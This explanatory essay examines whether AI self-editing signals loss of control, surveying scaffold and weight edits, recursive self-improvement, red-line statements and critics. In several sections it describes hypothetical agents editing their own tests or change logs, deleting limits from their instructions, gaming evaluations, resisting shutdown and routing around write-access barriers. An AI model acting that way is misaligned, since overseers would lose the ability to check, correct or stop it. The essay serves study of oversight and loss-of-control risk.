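# Self-modification by AI systems as a warning sign of loss of control

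## What an AI system can change about itself, and what loss of control means

Self-modification, or self-editing, is a lasting change an AI system makes to its own implementation that affects its later behavior. Some AI agents now keep notes between jobs, some write their own tools, and a few research systems rewrite the code they run on. Researchers disagree about what this means for safety. Some regard any self-editing as an early step toward people losing control of AI. Others consider it ordinary software engineering, at least while it stays within limits. A third group wants to know the conditions of an edit before judging it. These groups often use the same words to mean different things.

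### Models and scaffolds

A large language model takes in text and produces text. Its output depends on its weights, which are usually billions of numbers inside the model. Training adjusts the weights, and developers then normally freeze them. A frozen model by itself retains no information from one conversation to the next and cannot open a file or send an email.

The scaffold, which many engineers call the harness, is the ordinary program code, instructions and tools that turn a model into an agent. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), describes an agent as the model plus the harness. The scaffold composes the text that goes to the model, reads the reply, runs any tool the reply calls for, passes back the result and repeats this until the task is done. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) also counts memory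 stores and stopping rules as parts of the scaffold, and calls edits to it the most concrete form of an agent rewriting itself. This is because people can barely interpret a model's weights, while a scaffold consists of text and code, which language models are good at editing.

An agent that drafts an answer, criticises the draft and improves it has not edited itself, because the next task starts from the same system as before. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Improves, Who Drives It* that even if someone keeps the improved answer, the agent has improved only when something reusable in the model or the harness has changed. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), however, lists Self-Refine, a draft-and-revise method of this kind, as self-modification at the level of the prompt. Self-Refine would not qualify under the first definition, because it makes no lasting change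 to the model or the harness.

### The layers of self-editing

An agent that handles a company's invoices could change several parts of itself without changing the model's weights. The smallest edit it can make is to its memory. It might save a note that one supplier always bills in Swiss francs, then read that note before it starts work the next month. It might also edit its instructions, the text that the scaffold shows the model on every run, by adding a line about checking for duplicate invoices. It might make itself a tool, such as a short script that converts currencies. Or it might change the scaffold code so that a second call to the model checks every payment that the first call prepares. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) divides scaffold edits in nearly the same way, into prompts, memory, tools and the scaffold as a whole.

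The next layer is the weights, which a model usually changes through training rather than by overwriting individual numbers. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) describes a cycle in which the model collects or generates examples, the model or an automatic filter selects the good ones, and a training program uses those to produce new weights. The invoice agent could gather last quarter's corrected invoices and start a short round of extra training on them. *Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) explains that this differs in kind from the earlier edits because new weights change "the interpreter of the instruction", whereas a new self-description changes the instruction itself.

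The last layer is the training code of a successor. When a coding agent at an AI company fixes the script that feeds data to the company's next model, it changes that model. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a progression from chatbots that wrote snippets of code, to today's agents that delegate hours of work to other agents, to possible future agents that build and train models themselves. As of May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude wrote over 80% of the code that the company merged, according to Chen and colleagues. That figure covers all kinds of code, though, and people still largely chose which research problems to pursue.

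It would be natural to assume that danger rises steadily from the first of these layers to the last. Tallam's scheme suggests otherwise. It gives each layer a "governance load",

$$g = \frac{\mu \, c \, (1 - r)}{o + \varepsilon}$$

where $\mu$ is how often the layer changes, $c$ how strongly it affects later behaviour, $r$ how easily people can reverse a change and $o$ how easily they can observe it. (The small constant $\varepsilon$ only prevents division by zero.) With Tallam's illustrative inputs, an agent's written self-description scores 0.02, its memory 0.61 and its weights 0.90. The inputs are guesses, as Tallam says, so the scores carry no more authority than the reasoning behind them. But the reasoning about memory is good. Anyone can read a stored note, and hardly anyone can tell how much it will sway a decision three months later.

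### The oversight machinery

The oversight mechanisms are, at least in principle, separate from all these layers. They are the tests, logs, limits, permissions and shutdown functions that people use to check and stop a system. For the invoice agent, they include the record of payments, the limit on what the agent may pay without a signature, the sample invoices that staff run through the agent each week, and the switch that turns it off.

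In the software, the separation is often less clean. Chen and colleagues list stopping rules among the contents of the harness, and Liu and colleagues list runtime control mechanisms. An agent with free write access to its scaffold may therefore be able to change some of the controls meant to stop or limit it. Whether it can remove a limit depends largely on where the limit is set. For example, an agent can delete a 5,000-euro ceiling from its instructions by editing them, but that edit doesn't affect a ceiling set in the bank's software.

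People need this machinery to correct everything else, so it matters whether the agent's edits can reach it. If the agent writes a false note about a supplier, someone can find the entry in the log and delete it, unless the agent can also edit the log so that nobody knows to look. Self-improving systems typically keep the edits that score well on some test, and an edit that makes the test easier scores well too. Even without ill intent, a system that can edit its own test may therefore make the test easier without getting better at its work. Chen and colleagues, who surveyed 1,250 papers, consider the most consequential case to be a system that rewrites its own definition of "better" with no human reviewing the change.

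### What makes self-editing bounded

Bounded self-editing is self-modification that people have limited in advance to named parts of the system and can reverse. Whether self-editing is bounded depends on which parts the system can edit, who approves a change, whether it is logged, and whether people can undo it.

The test of scope applies an old security principle, least privilege, to self-editing. Least privilege is the first of ten principles for managing agents in the companion report to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) applies the same idea to skills, the reusable procedures that some agents write for themselves. It argues that an agent cannot exceed its original scope if it can build new skills only from tools on an approved list. That is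 true only if the approved tools are narrow, because a single tool that can run any command on the computer would make the list meaningless.

On approval, Chen and colleagues distinguish three arrangements. A person may review every change; an automatic check may pass changes while people audit the results and decide what goes into use; or the system may propose, check and apply its own changes with no human review. The first two can count as bounded, provided the system cannot alter the check. (Chen and colleagues have a neighbouring term, "bounded self-refinement", for improvement against a fixed outside evaluator. It covers approval and says little about logs or reversal.)

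Logging is the easiest test for anything made of text to pass. The *Hitchhiker's Guide* recommends keeping skills under version control, as programmers do with code, so that every addition, change and deletion is recorded with a time and an author, human or agent. Changes to weights are harder to log usefully, because a log can record that a training run took place but cannot show in readable form how it changed the model's behaviour. The guide advises against any weight-level self-modification in production systems.

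Reversing a change to an AI system can fail in a way that is easy to overlook. Tallam gave an agent built on GPT-4.1 mini a self-description that favoured careful, hedged answers, then replaced it with one that favoured quick, decisive action. The agent worked under the new description for a while and stored memories. Tallam then restored the old description but left the memories in place. On five tasks, such as deciding whether to roll out a security patch with incomplete information, a second model scored how strongly the answers showed the decisive style. The untouched agent scored 2.0, the edited agent with memories 7.0 and the restored agent 5.4. So about two-thirds of the shift, (5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68, remained after the old description was restored.

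This experiment supports a stricter reading of the test, in which undoing an edit also requires people to identify and restore whatever the edit went on to change. But the experiment was very small, with one model family and another language model as judge. It also doesn't show that the change in the agent was irreversible, since wiping its memories as well might have fully restored it.

### Recursive self-improvement

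Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which an AI system improves itself or builds a better successor, and the result is better at making the next improvement. Recursive self-improvement and self-editing can each occur without the other, though people often treat them as the same.

Liu and colleagues write one round of improvement as

$$X^{(k+1)} = \mathcal{I}^{(k)}\left(X^{(k)}; \Phi^{(k)}\right)$$

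Here $X$ is the thing that changes, $\Phi$ is the feedback on how well it works, and $\mathcal{I}$ is the improver, the mechanism that proposes, evaluates and applies changes. Plain self-editing changes $X$ but not $\mathcal{I}$, whereas recursion requires $\mathcal{I}$ to get better as well. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) turns this into a test for any system: does a change that the system keeps alter how it produces the next one?

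The invoice agent fails that test. After a year it may have a thousand notes on suppliers and be much better at invoices, but it still writes notes by the same rule and is no better at improving itself than on its first day. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) calls this kind of change persistent adaptation and reserves "recursive development" for changes to the procedures that generate, evaluate or admit later updates. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own code, comes closer to passing the test because each modified agent takes part in making the next.

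The reverse case is a team of agents that writes the training code for a new model, chooses its data and runs the experiments. The agents may finish the new model without changing their own notes, scaffolds or weights. The loop is still recursive if the new model does the same research better and goes on to help build another. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the general point that the loop can run through an arrangement of AI agents, people, automated evaluators and computers, and that I. J. Good's 1965 argument about machines that design better machines does not depend on one program rewriting its own code. Someone who watched only for agents that edit their own files would miss this route.

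### Loss of control

Loss of control means that people can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse what an AI system does. This definition closely follows *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses a narrower definition, in which one or more general-purpose systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. A bill that two US senators introduced in September 2025 treats the term far more broadly. Its loss-of-control scenarios include a system that alters safety constraints without authorization, one that subverts shutdown mechanisms and one that deviates from its operators' rules, which, read literally, could cover an invoice agent that skips a required signature.

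Because the definitions vary so widely, *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) proposes degrees of loss of control. It places twelve scenarios from the literature on scales of severity and persistence, and draws three rough categories from them. "Deviation" covers harm that people can contain fairly easily. "Bounded" loss of control (unrelated to bounded self-editing) does great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, up to human extinction. Stix and colleagues worry that without such distinctions people will raise false alarms over small incidents and miss the early signs of large ones. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) builds on a similar distinction among the most severe cases, between control that people could regain at extreme cost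 and control that they could not regain at all.

Loss of control can be active or passive. In active loss, the AI system undermines the measures that constrain it, for example by rewriting its own permissions. In passive loss, people stop exercising meaningful oversight, usually because they have come to rely on the system. For example, office staff might approve two hundred self-edits a day without reading any of them, so that the edits still formally meet the approval test. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that people can also lose control through disruption alone, without any AI gaining it.

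### Warning signs and risk factors

Doctors distinguish risk factors, which make a disease more likely, from warning signs, which suggest that a patient already has it. Smoking is a risk factor for lung cancer, while coughing up blood is a warning sign. A good way to tell them apart is to ask what removing them would change. A smoker who quits lowers the chance of a tumour, but a patient who suppresses the cough still has the same tumour. Some conditions are both, such as high blood pressure, which damages the kidneys and can also be the first sign that they are already diseased.

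For AI systems, a warning sign is an observation that should raise one's estimate that a system is heading toward loss of control. A risk factor is a condition that itself makes loss of control more likely, whether or not it reveals anything about the system. Bengio and colleagues write that loss of control would require sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment that offers the opportunity. The access and permissions that people grant are part of the deployment and are risk factors. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues apply the intelligence services' method of indications and warning to AI, looking for signs of a harmful propensity such as covert attempts to evade oversight.

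Self-editing can be a risk factor or a warning sign, and much of the dispute comes from not specifying which is meant. The *Singapore Consensus* recommends tracking scaffold self-improvement as a precursor capability, alongside autonomous replication and resistance to shutdown. It adds that the results so far concern single components and do not show that current systems can cause a full loss of control. Such a capability is primarily a risk factor. Engineers who give an agent write access to its scaffold make some new accidents possible, but they learn nothing new about the agent. If the agent then edits a file it was instructed to leave alone, that is evidence about the agent, and it remains just as worrying after the engineers lock the file.

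## The case for treating any self-editing as a warning

The people who first made the case for alarm had no self-editing agents to study, so they reasoned about what a machine able to redesign machines would do. I. J. Good described where such a process might end, Eliezer Yudkowsky described how it might start from modest software, and Stephen Omohundro explained why a capable system might begin it without instructions. None of them proposed treating every self-edit as a warning. Others later came close to that conclusion, which needs further arguments.

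### Machines that design better machines

The British mathematician and statistician Good had the core of the idea by 1959. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good, 1959), he expected an "explosion" as soon as people could use one machine to design a better one. He thought it might end in utopia or in the extermination of the human race.

The version that people quote comes from Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Its first premise is that a machine could far surpass every intellectual activity of any human, which is what Good meant by "ultraintelligent". Its second is that designing machines is one of those activities. Such a machine could therefore design better machines than people can, those machines could do the same, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good concluded that people would never need to invent anything else,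 on a condition that Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* includes in its quotation: the machine must be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". (The condition sometimes goes missing. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, stops quoting just before it.)

For the argument to work, an increase in intelligence must also bring a proportionate increase in the ability to design the next generation, a premise Good left unstated. The philosopher David Chalmers, whose version Yampolskiy summarises, calls this the proportionality thesis. If every generation is 10% better at design than the one before, then after fifty generations the machines are about 117 times better than the first. But if the gain halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the total improvement never gets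 much beyond 21%.

Good saw none of this as a reason to hold back. The 1965 paper opens by claiming that human survival depends on building the machine early. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) even recommended letting a machine improve itself, reasoning that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement.

### Seed AI

Good's argument starts from a machine that outdoes every human at everything. In the early 2000s Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, proposed starting with a much less capable program, a "seed AI" that its builders design from the outset to understand, modify and improve itself. At first it can only speed up its own code, as an optimising compiler does, and human programmers do nearly all the work. Later it improves a few small components, then larger ones, until it contributes as much as the programmers do.

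Yudkowsky's main premise is that this kind of growth has no precedent. Human knowledge has grown at an accelerating rate, but the brains that produce it have stayed much the same for tens of thousands of years, whereas in a seed AI the part that makes the improvements also improves. Yudkowsky also argued that one improvement can reveal others, so a small change may have disproportionately large effects. If each round of improvements eventually reveals enough for the next, progress continues without the programmers, and Yudkowsky saw no reason for it to stop at the human level.

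Yudkowsky admitted that he had no idea at what point self-improvement would become open-ended, and this is the strongest support his account gives the case for alarm. If nobody can locate that point, it makes sense to start worrying well before it. But his account also gives a reason for calm, because he expected the loop to need a fairly intelligent system to begin with, since a weak one would soon use up the improvements it could find.

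### Omohundro's drives

Good and Yudkowsky both imagined people starting the process. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007, published in a conference volume in 2008), Omohundro argued that advanced systems would tend to improve themselves whatever goals people gave them. By "drives" he meant tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted".

Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, illustrated the argument with a chess-playing robot. The main premise is that an intelligent system chooses the actions most likely to achieve its goal. Changing its own software is an unusually valuable action, because a faster algorithm helps in every later game, so the robot will tend to improve itself. By the same reasoning, it will protect its goal from alteration, acquire resources and resist being unplugged, since it could then no longer play chess. The conclusion is that a system can cause harm even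 if its goal is harmless.

Talk of what machines "want" is shorthand here. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, Salib (2026) notes that such language can be metaphorical, since the arguments only require a system that acts as if it had reasons and fears. But Salib disputes that such a system would want to improve itself.

Omohundro's practical advice weighs against using the drives to support a ban. He called the effort to prevent self-improvement hopeless and recommended accepting it and working on the systems' goals. If engineers withhold access to the machine code, he argued, a powerful system will try to get around the barrier. It might build a second agent to do the forbidden computation, or add a layer of software on top of itself and edit that.

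The theory is also about sufficiently powerful systems. When an agent saves notes because its developers told it to, that isn't evidence about its drives. An unrequested edit would be more informative if it had no simpler explanation.

### The Beijing red line and its successors

The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) is the closest thing to an official statement of the alarmed position. It came from the March 2024 Beijing meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series that brings together Chinese and Western experts. The statement lists five lines that AI systems should not cross. The first rules out any system that can replicate or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". The others concern power seeking, help with weapons of mass destruction, serious cyberattacks and deception.

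The statement had 24 signatories, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. They included three winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour: Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao. Silicon UK also lists Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. Other signatories included Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice minister of foreign affairs; Xue Lan, a dean at Tsinghua University; UK government officials; Zhang Peng of the AI company Zhipu AI; and Li Hang of ByteDance. The statement is not binding, so it does not commit either company to anything.

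The wording is stricter than it first looks. It concerns what a system is able to do, so a system could cross the line before editing anything. It also requires both human approval and human assistance, and standing permission to make edits overnight might not provide both. On a literal reading, the invoice agent crosses the line if its notes make it better at handling invoices and nobody helped write them. The signatories may well have had larger improvements in mind. A ban on unapproved self-improvement is still narrower than a warning about any self-editing, because many edits improve nothing and people approve many others.

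Similar language has appeared since. In September 2025 a group that included Nobel laureates and AI developers called for international red lines with robust enforcement by the end of 2026. It did not specify the lines, though Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for 'red lines' on AI* notes that many of the group had signed an earlier statement against autonomous replication and other behaviour. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, is more specific. It came from a meeting in New Orleans in January and, under the heading "No Reckless Architectures", rules out designing AI systems so that they can "autonomously self-improve".

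Its president, the physicist Anthony Aguirre, was blunter that September. In an interview for ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), he called the push towards fully autonomous AI research probably "the worst idea in the history of humanity". He was talking about systems that design their successors, which then design their own, and such systems are very different from an agent that keeps notes.

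The Nobel laureates and others who met at the Vatican in July 2026 took a narrower position. The Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026) opposes fully automated recursive self-improvement only where people lack the means to monitor the systems and, if necessary, halt them.

So the scientists who come closest to the strong position mostly object to self-improvement that is autonomous, recursive or unapproved. Treating any self-editing as a warning requires a further argument that small and supervised edits matter too. There are four such arguments, and they are independent enough that one can fail without weakening the others.

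### Write access as a barrier

A system that cannot change any part of its own implementation cannot improve it. Any runaway loop requires the system to write to something that shapes its later behaviour, which it cannot do while people withhold write access. Granting that access removes a barrier that would stop every such loop.

This makes self-editing a risk factor, since engineers who take the access away again lower the danger, whatever the system is like.

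The argument requires its premise to hold in every case, but a barrier around an agent's own files doesn't stop a team of agents from writing a successor's training code. The Beijing signatories allowed for this by counting the creation of new systems "of similar or greater abilities" as self-improvement. This fixes the premise, but it also applies the warning to much of the ordinary work of AI companies, where models already write a large part of the code.

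There is also a limit to how much anyone can infer from a missing barrier, even if every path does lead through it. Let $W$ mean that a system has write access to itself and $R$ that it goes on to escape control through runaway self-improvement. If $R$ cannot happen without $W$, then

$$P(R \mid W) = \frac{P(R)}{P(W)}$$

If one system in a hundred has write access, learning that a particular system has it multiplies the estimate of danger by a hundred. If half of all systems have it, the estimate only doubles, and if nearly all do, it barely changes. Blocking write access may matter just as much as before, but having it no longer distinguishes the dangerous systems. This applies especially when any self-editing counts as a warning. Yampolskiy observed in 2015 that self-modifying software was already common, and gave the example of computer viruses that rewrite their own code to hide from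 scanners without getting better at anything.

Omohundro's objection that a powerful system will find a way around the barrier is less damaging than it sounds. Withholding write access works best on systems too weak to get around it, and people have to decide about access while the systems are still weak. But if the objection is right, the barrier only delays self-modification, and people who rely on it need a plan for using the delay.

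### A tested system and an edited one

Suppose the staff run 500 sample invoices through the agent on Monday, including some fraudulent ones, and it handles all of them safely. On Wednesday it edits its instructions to exempt suppliers with fifty clean invoices from further checks. The edited agent may be just as safe as the version that passed on Monday, but nobody has tested it.

Yampolskiy states the principle for mathematical proofs, where it is strictest. A proof that a program is safe applies to particular source code, and people must redo it when the code changes. Test results lose less of their value after an edit, since an edited agent usually behaves much as it did before. Yampolskiy worries more about errors accumulating over many edits, which he compares to mutations accumulating in living things. An error that doesn't harm performance is hard to detect, so it can persist, and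 later errors can build on it until the system malfunctions or starts to misjudge its own next version.

Some made-up numbers show why people who hold this view object even to small edits. If each edit has a one in a thousand chance of breaking some safe behaviour unnoticed, and the edits are independent, then the chance of at least one such break after a thousand edits is

$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 0.63$$

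An agent that edits itself thirty times a day gets there in about five weeks.

The Beijing statement strengthens this argument by calling on developers to demonstrate convincingly that their systems will not cross the red lines, through rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. A follow-up from the Venice meeting, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, would have developers make that demonstration to their national authorities. If the burden of proof lies with developers, they need to show again that a system is safe each time it edits itself.

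Self-editing is a risk factor here too, because it weakens the assurance that earlier tests gave. It does not show that the system is unsafe, just as a lapsed certificate does not show that a lift is faulty. The argument depends on people not repeating the tests, or on the tests missing what the edit broke. Programmers routinely change software and rerun their tests automatically after each change. Yampolskiy, too, suspects that checking a slightly modified program may be easier than checking a new one. (Whether a system could itself prove that its successor keeps the same goals is a separate problem in logic.) But safety tests for AI only sample behaviour, and an edit can alter what happens in a situation that nobody tested. An unexamined edit should worry people where this is likely, but if the tests are easy to repeat and cover the relevant behaviour, the better response is to run them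 again.

### Permissions that widen

In January the company lets the invoice agent keep notes. Nothing goes wrong, and correcting the agent's instructions by hand is tedious, so in March the company lets it edit those too. By June the agent is writing its own tools. In September someone points out that the engineers have approved each of its last 300 changes, and that their approval is now the slowest part of the process. Nobody decided to hand over control of the scaffold, and the company would have refused if someone had proposed it in January.

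This argument is about how people decide to grant access. Granting an agent access once makes people more likely to grant it more later, even if the first grant is harmless and the agent behaves perfectly. The agent's good behaviour drives this process, since an early failure would probably end it.

The company's reasoning from one step to the next contains a statistical mistake. If 300 edits in a row go well, a standard rule of thumb puts the failure rate below 3/300, or 1%, with 95% confidence. That bound applies to more edits of the same kind under the same conditions. It gives hardly any information about edits to the scaffold or edits that nobody reviews.

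AI development has been moving in this direction. Elon Musk said in March 2026 that "humans are gradually getting less and less in the loop" in improving the models at xAI, his AI company, ABC News reports. In September, Anthropic announced that AI was leading about 26% of its research and development work and collaborating on 90%, according to *What "RSI" means* (Scribner, 2026). "Leading" meant that the model could complete most of a task from a general instruction, with people still supervising.

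These examples show people delegating more as the systems improve, but they don't show that an early, limited grant caused the later ones, which the argument requires. Companies might have handed over the same work anyway once the models could do it. Many permissions also stay unchanged for decades, like the rule that a large payment needs two signatures, usually because someone outside the team would notice a change. OpenAI has said that whether to pursue rapid recursive self-improvement must depend on its ability to preserve human control and on informed democratic choices. If a company can keep a commitment like that, a small grant is less likely to lead to larger ones. The case for alarm rests on doubt that companies will keep such commitments while their competitors are also moving ahead.

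### An alarm early enough to use

The remaining argument is that people should treat self-edits as warnings even though most are harmless. By the time the signs of danger are unmistakable, a system may be improving too quickly for anyone to intervene, or may be resisting intervention, as Omohundro's chess robot would. Early warnings would then be worth having even if most were false alarms, because a more accurate warning could come too late.

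The chief executive of Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety, used reasoning of this kind at the AI Seoul Summit. Since the future of AI is highly uncertain, the stakes are large and progress may be exponential, people should apply the precautionary principle and agree on red lines urgently. The speech was about red lines in general. Applied to self-editing, the argument comes down to a comparison of costs. An alarm is worth raising when

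$$p \, L > c$$

where $p$ is the chance that the edit is the start of real trouble which a response would avert, $L$ is the loss from that trouble, and $c$ is the cost of stopping to check. If a check costs 1,000 euros and the loss would be a billion, the alarm is worthwhile whenever the chance of trouble is greater than one in a million.

This is the only one of the four arguments that uses self-editing as a warning sign, but it provides no evidence that self-editing systems are heading toward loss of control. It lowers the amount of evidence people should demand before they act, almost to nothing if the possible loss is large enough. Human extinction is a very large loss, so by the same reasoning a faster chip or a clever new hire at an AI company would also count as a warning sign. The argument's defenders need a separate reason to single out self-editing, and the most plausible one is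 the argument about write access.

Each false alarm also does more harm when there are many of them. People put up with a smoke detector that goes off over burnt toast because it happens once a month and they can see the toast. If ten thousand agents save notes every night and each note raises an alarm, staff will stop looking within a week and miss the alarm that matters. A crude early alarm is only worth having if it goes off rarely or is very quick to check.

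The argument then depends on whether later signs would come too late. Aguirre thinks speed is the main problem, because AI works much faster than people do and the research accelerates as AI takes on more of it. Yampolskiy left open how long the process would take, listing possible durations from seconds to years, and whether people could pause it partway. People can wait for stronger evidence than a saved note if the process takes years and they can pause it, but not if it takes days.

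AI-enabled cyberattacks are another possible early warning, and they are harder to mistake for routine maintenance than self-editing is. Bengio, Yao and Russell, who signed the Beijing statement, signed another in London in 2026. According to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), it treats the spread of such attacks as a warning about later dangers, including loss of control over increasingly autonomous systems.

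## The case for treating bounded self-editing as ordinary engineering

Most arguments against treating self-editing as a warning sign come from people writing about broader questions. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, reject the view of AI as a separate species that might escape its makers' control. Other critics doubt that an intelligence explosion will happen, and the engineers who build self-editing agents defend their work on practical grounds. Hardly any of them claim that every form of self-editing is harmless. But together their arguments suggest that self-editing is ordinary software maintenance if an agent can edit only certain parts of itself and people can undo the edits.

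### Limits outside the system

Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) describes AI as a tool that people can and should keep control of, and argues that this requires no drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are, and expect it to transform the economy over decades.

*AI as Normal Technology* barely mentions self-improvement, which surprised some critics. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, explained that self-improvement would not change their conclusions. Many of the limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, and they think limits belong there because a system cannot overcome them by improving its own design.

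They don't apply this to self-editing agents, but doing so is easy. However good the invoice agent becomes at its job, its edits cannot raise the payment limit in the bank's software. An assessment of how much harm the agent could do should therefore start with that limit and the people who sign for large payments, since the agent's notes matter much less.

The weak point is that an outside limit fails once the agent can reach it or persuade someone to lift it, and a more capable agent would be better at both. Narayanan and Kapoor think that people can control AI systems without first solving alignment, the problem of giving a system the goals its makers intend, and that doing so isn't particularly hard. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, disputes this and the claim that AI progress has strict speed limits.

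Others accept that AI is speeding up AI research but expect friction to limit the speedup. In *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert (2026) argues that ten thousand copies of similar models will mostly have similar ideas, and that people will still decide which experiments get computing resources. *RSI Is the New AGI* (2026) quotes Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, on "data and compute bottlenecks".

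Kirgis, Kapoor, Schwartz and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, tested one possible bottleneck. They gave AI agents the research questions from two unpublished papers, thousands of dollars' worth of computing and six days. The researchers who had written the papers rejected both of the agents' attempts. The agents had dropped their most ambitious ideas within a day, and when their own automated reviews found problems, they added caveats instead of changing their approach. Two papers are a tiny sample, though, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the work. In September 2026 Narayanan chose not to rely on such weaknesses, because AI might soon overcome them.

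Kirgis and colleagues also appeal to Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design about how much the slow part of a job holds back the whole. If AI does a share $p$ of the work $s$ times faster, and the rest goes at the old speed, then the whole job speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1 - p) + p/s}$$

Amdahl's law is reassuring only if a large part of research stays slow. If half the work becomes a hundred times faster, research as a whole goes about twice as fast, but if 90% of it does, research goes about nine times as fast.

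People can reject all of this and still think that self-editing is the wrong thing to worry about. Five arguments support that narrower claim, and most depend on the edits staying bounded.

### An alarm that never stops

An alarm triggered by every self-edit would go off constantly. The invoice agent edits itself when it saves a note about Swiss francs, and so does a chatbot that stores its user's dietary preferences or a coding agent that keeps a useful script for next time. Phones and browsers also replace their own code overnight, although people wrote the new version.

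Kapoor and Narayanan also argued in May 2026, in the newsletter that shares their essay's name, that precautionary regulations need a stronger justification because they restrict people based on expected harms rather than harms that have happened. This is particularly so when a less restrictive alternative exists. They were writing about government limits on AI companies, but an alarm that someone must respond to is also a restriction. The less restrictive alternative would be to log every edit and investigate the unusual ones.

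A practice can be common and still dangerous, as the use of asbestos was for decades, so the fact that self-editing is common doesn't show that it is safe. This is a reason to check edits for specific dangers, as inspectors check buildings for asbestos, but it doesn't justify an alarm for every edit.

The argument is also compatible with an alarm for unbounded edits, because these are still rare. Chen and colleagues found that agents almost always change a single component in a closed-off test environment, and developers check that component against a fixed benchmark. They found few systems that improve themselves without human review, so an alarm that responded only to those systems would seldom go off.

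### What a frozen model can gain

Most self-editing agents cannot change their weights. Better notes and tools help a model use the abilities it already has, but the gains are limited.

Some of the evidence Chen and colleagues collected fits this. On SkillsBench, a test of the reusable procedures that agents follow, procedures written by people raised the pass rate by 16.2 points, while those written by language models made no measurable difference. Several groups are working to close that gap. Another study compared 34 ways of improving a model's answers by using more computation on each question, such as having several copies debate. The largest gain over ordinary step-by-step reasoning was 7.1 points, at about twenty times the cost. An agent might add such methods to its own scaffold, though they aren't themselves self-editing.

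People who see self-editing as a warning sign can reply that nobody knows where the ceiling is, and that it moves. The Darwin Gödel Machine more than doubled its score on a standard coding test while its model stayed frozen. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) reports that the improvements also carried over to other models, including from one version of Claude to a later one. If the invoice company switches to a stronger model, the ceiling rises immediately, and the agent keeps a year's worth of edits that nobody has tested with the new model.

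The weights may not stay frozen either. Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* (2026) reports that Google's AI chief, Demis Hassabis, said in Davos that the company is exploring whether models can keep learning after training. Chen and colleagues count 87 papers on updating weights during use. The argument relies on frozen weights, so it doesn't apply to systems that update them this way.

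Even where the ceiling is real, it limits only the agent's abilities, and some harm requires no extra ability. The invoice agent doesn't need to become any smarter to delete its instruction to check for duplicates.

### Edits that people can read

Suppose the invoice agent decides to exempt suppliers with fifty clean invoices from further checks. If it does this by editing its instructions, a reviewer can see one new sentence in the diff (the list of lines that an edit adds and removes). The reviewer may then wonder whether a fraudster could earn the exemption by sending fifty small honest invoices first. If the agent had learned the same exemption through extra training, the reviewer would have billions of numbers from before the training and billions from after, and would have to discover the exemption by testing.

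Some engineers restrict self-editing to preserve this advantage. Chen and colleagues describe SHARP, a system for agents that trade on financial markets. Prices are so noisy that an agent free to rewrite its prompt can't tell a flaw in its reasoning from bad luck. SHARP therefore lets the agent change only a structured set of rules, which people can audit, compare with earlier versions and roll back. Chen and colleagues think the design would also work outside finance.

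The main advantage of readable edits is that people can review them before they take effect. The argument people often make that these edits are also easier to reverse is weaker than it looks. Engineers who have kept a copy of the old weights can put it back, while restoring a text file doesn't always restore the behaviour, as Tallam's experiment with stored memories showed. Chen and colleagues are more worried about a corrupted skill in a library that many agents share, because it can spread.

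The obvious objection is that people may not read every edit, even if they can. If an agent makes thirty edits a day and each needs ten minutes of review, reviewing that one agent takes five hours a day. Text can also mislead a reviewer. Researchers have built test attacks in which a skill's written description doesn't match what its code does.

This argument fails if the agent can edit its own change log. Chen and colleagues cite research concluding that safety controls should run outside the agent's own software, where the agent can't reach them.

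### Repairs

If nobody can change a piece of software, its bugs remain. When an agent makes a mistake every night, it is useful for the agent to find and fix the cause, perhaps by adding a safeguard.

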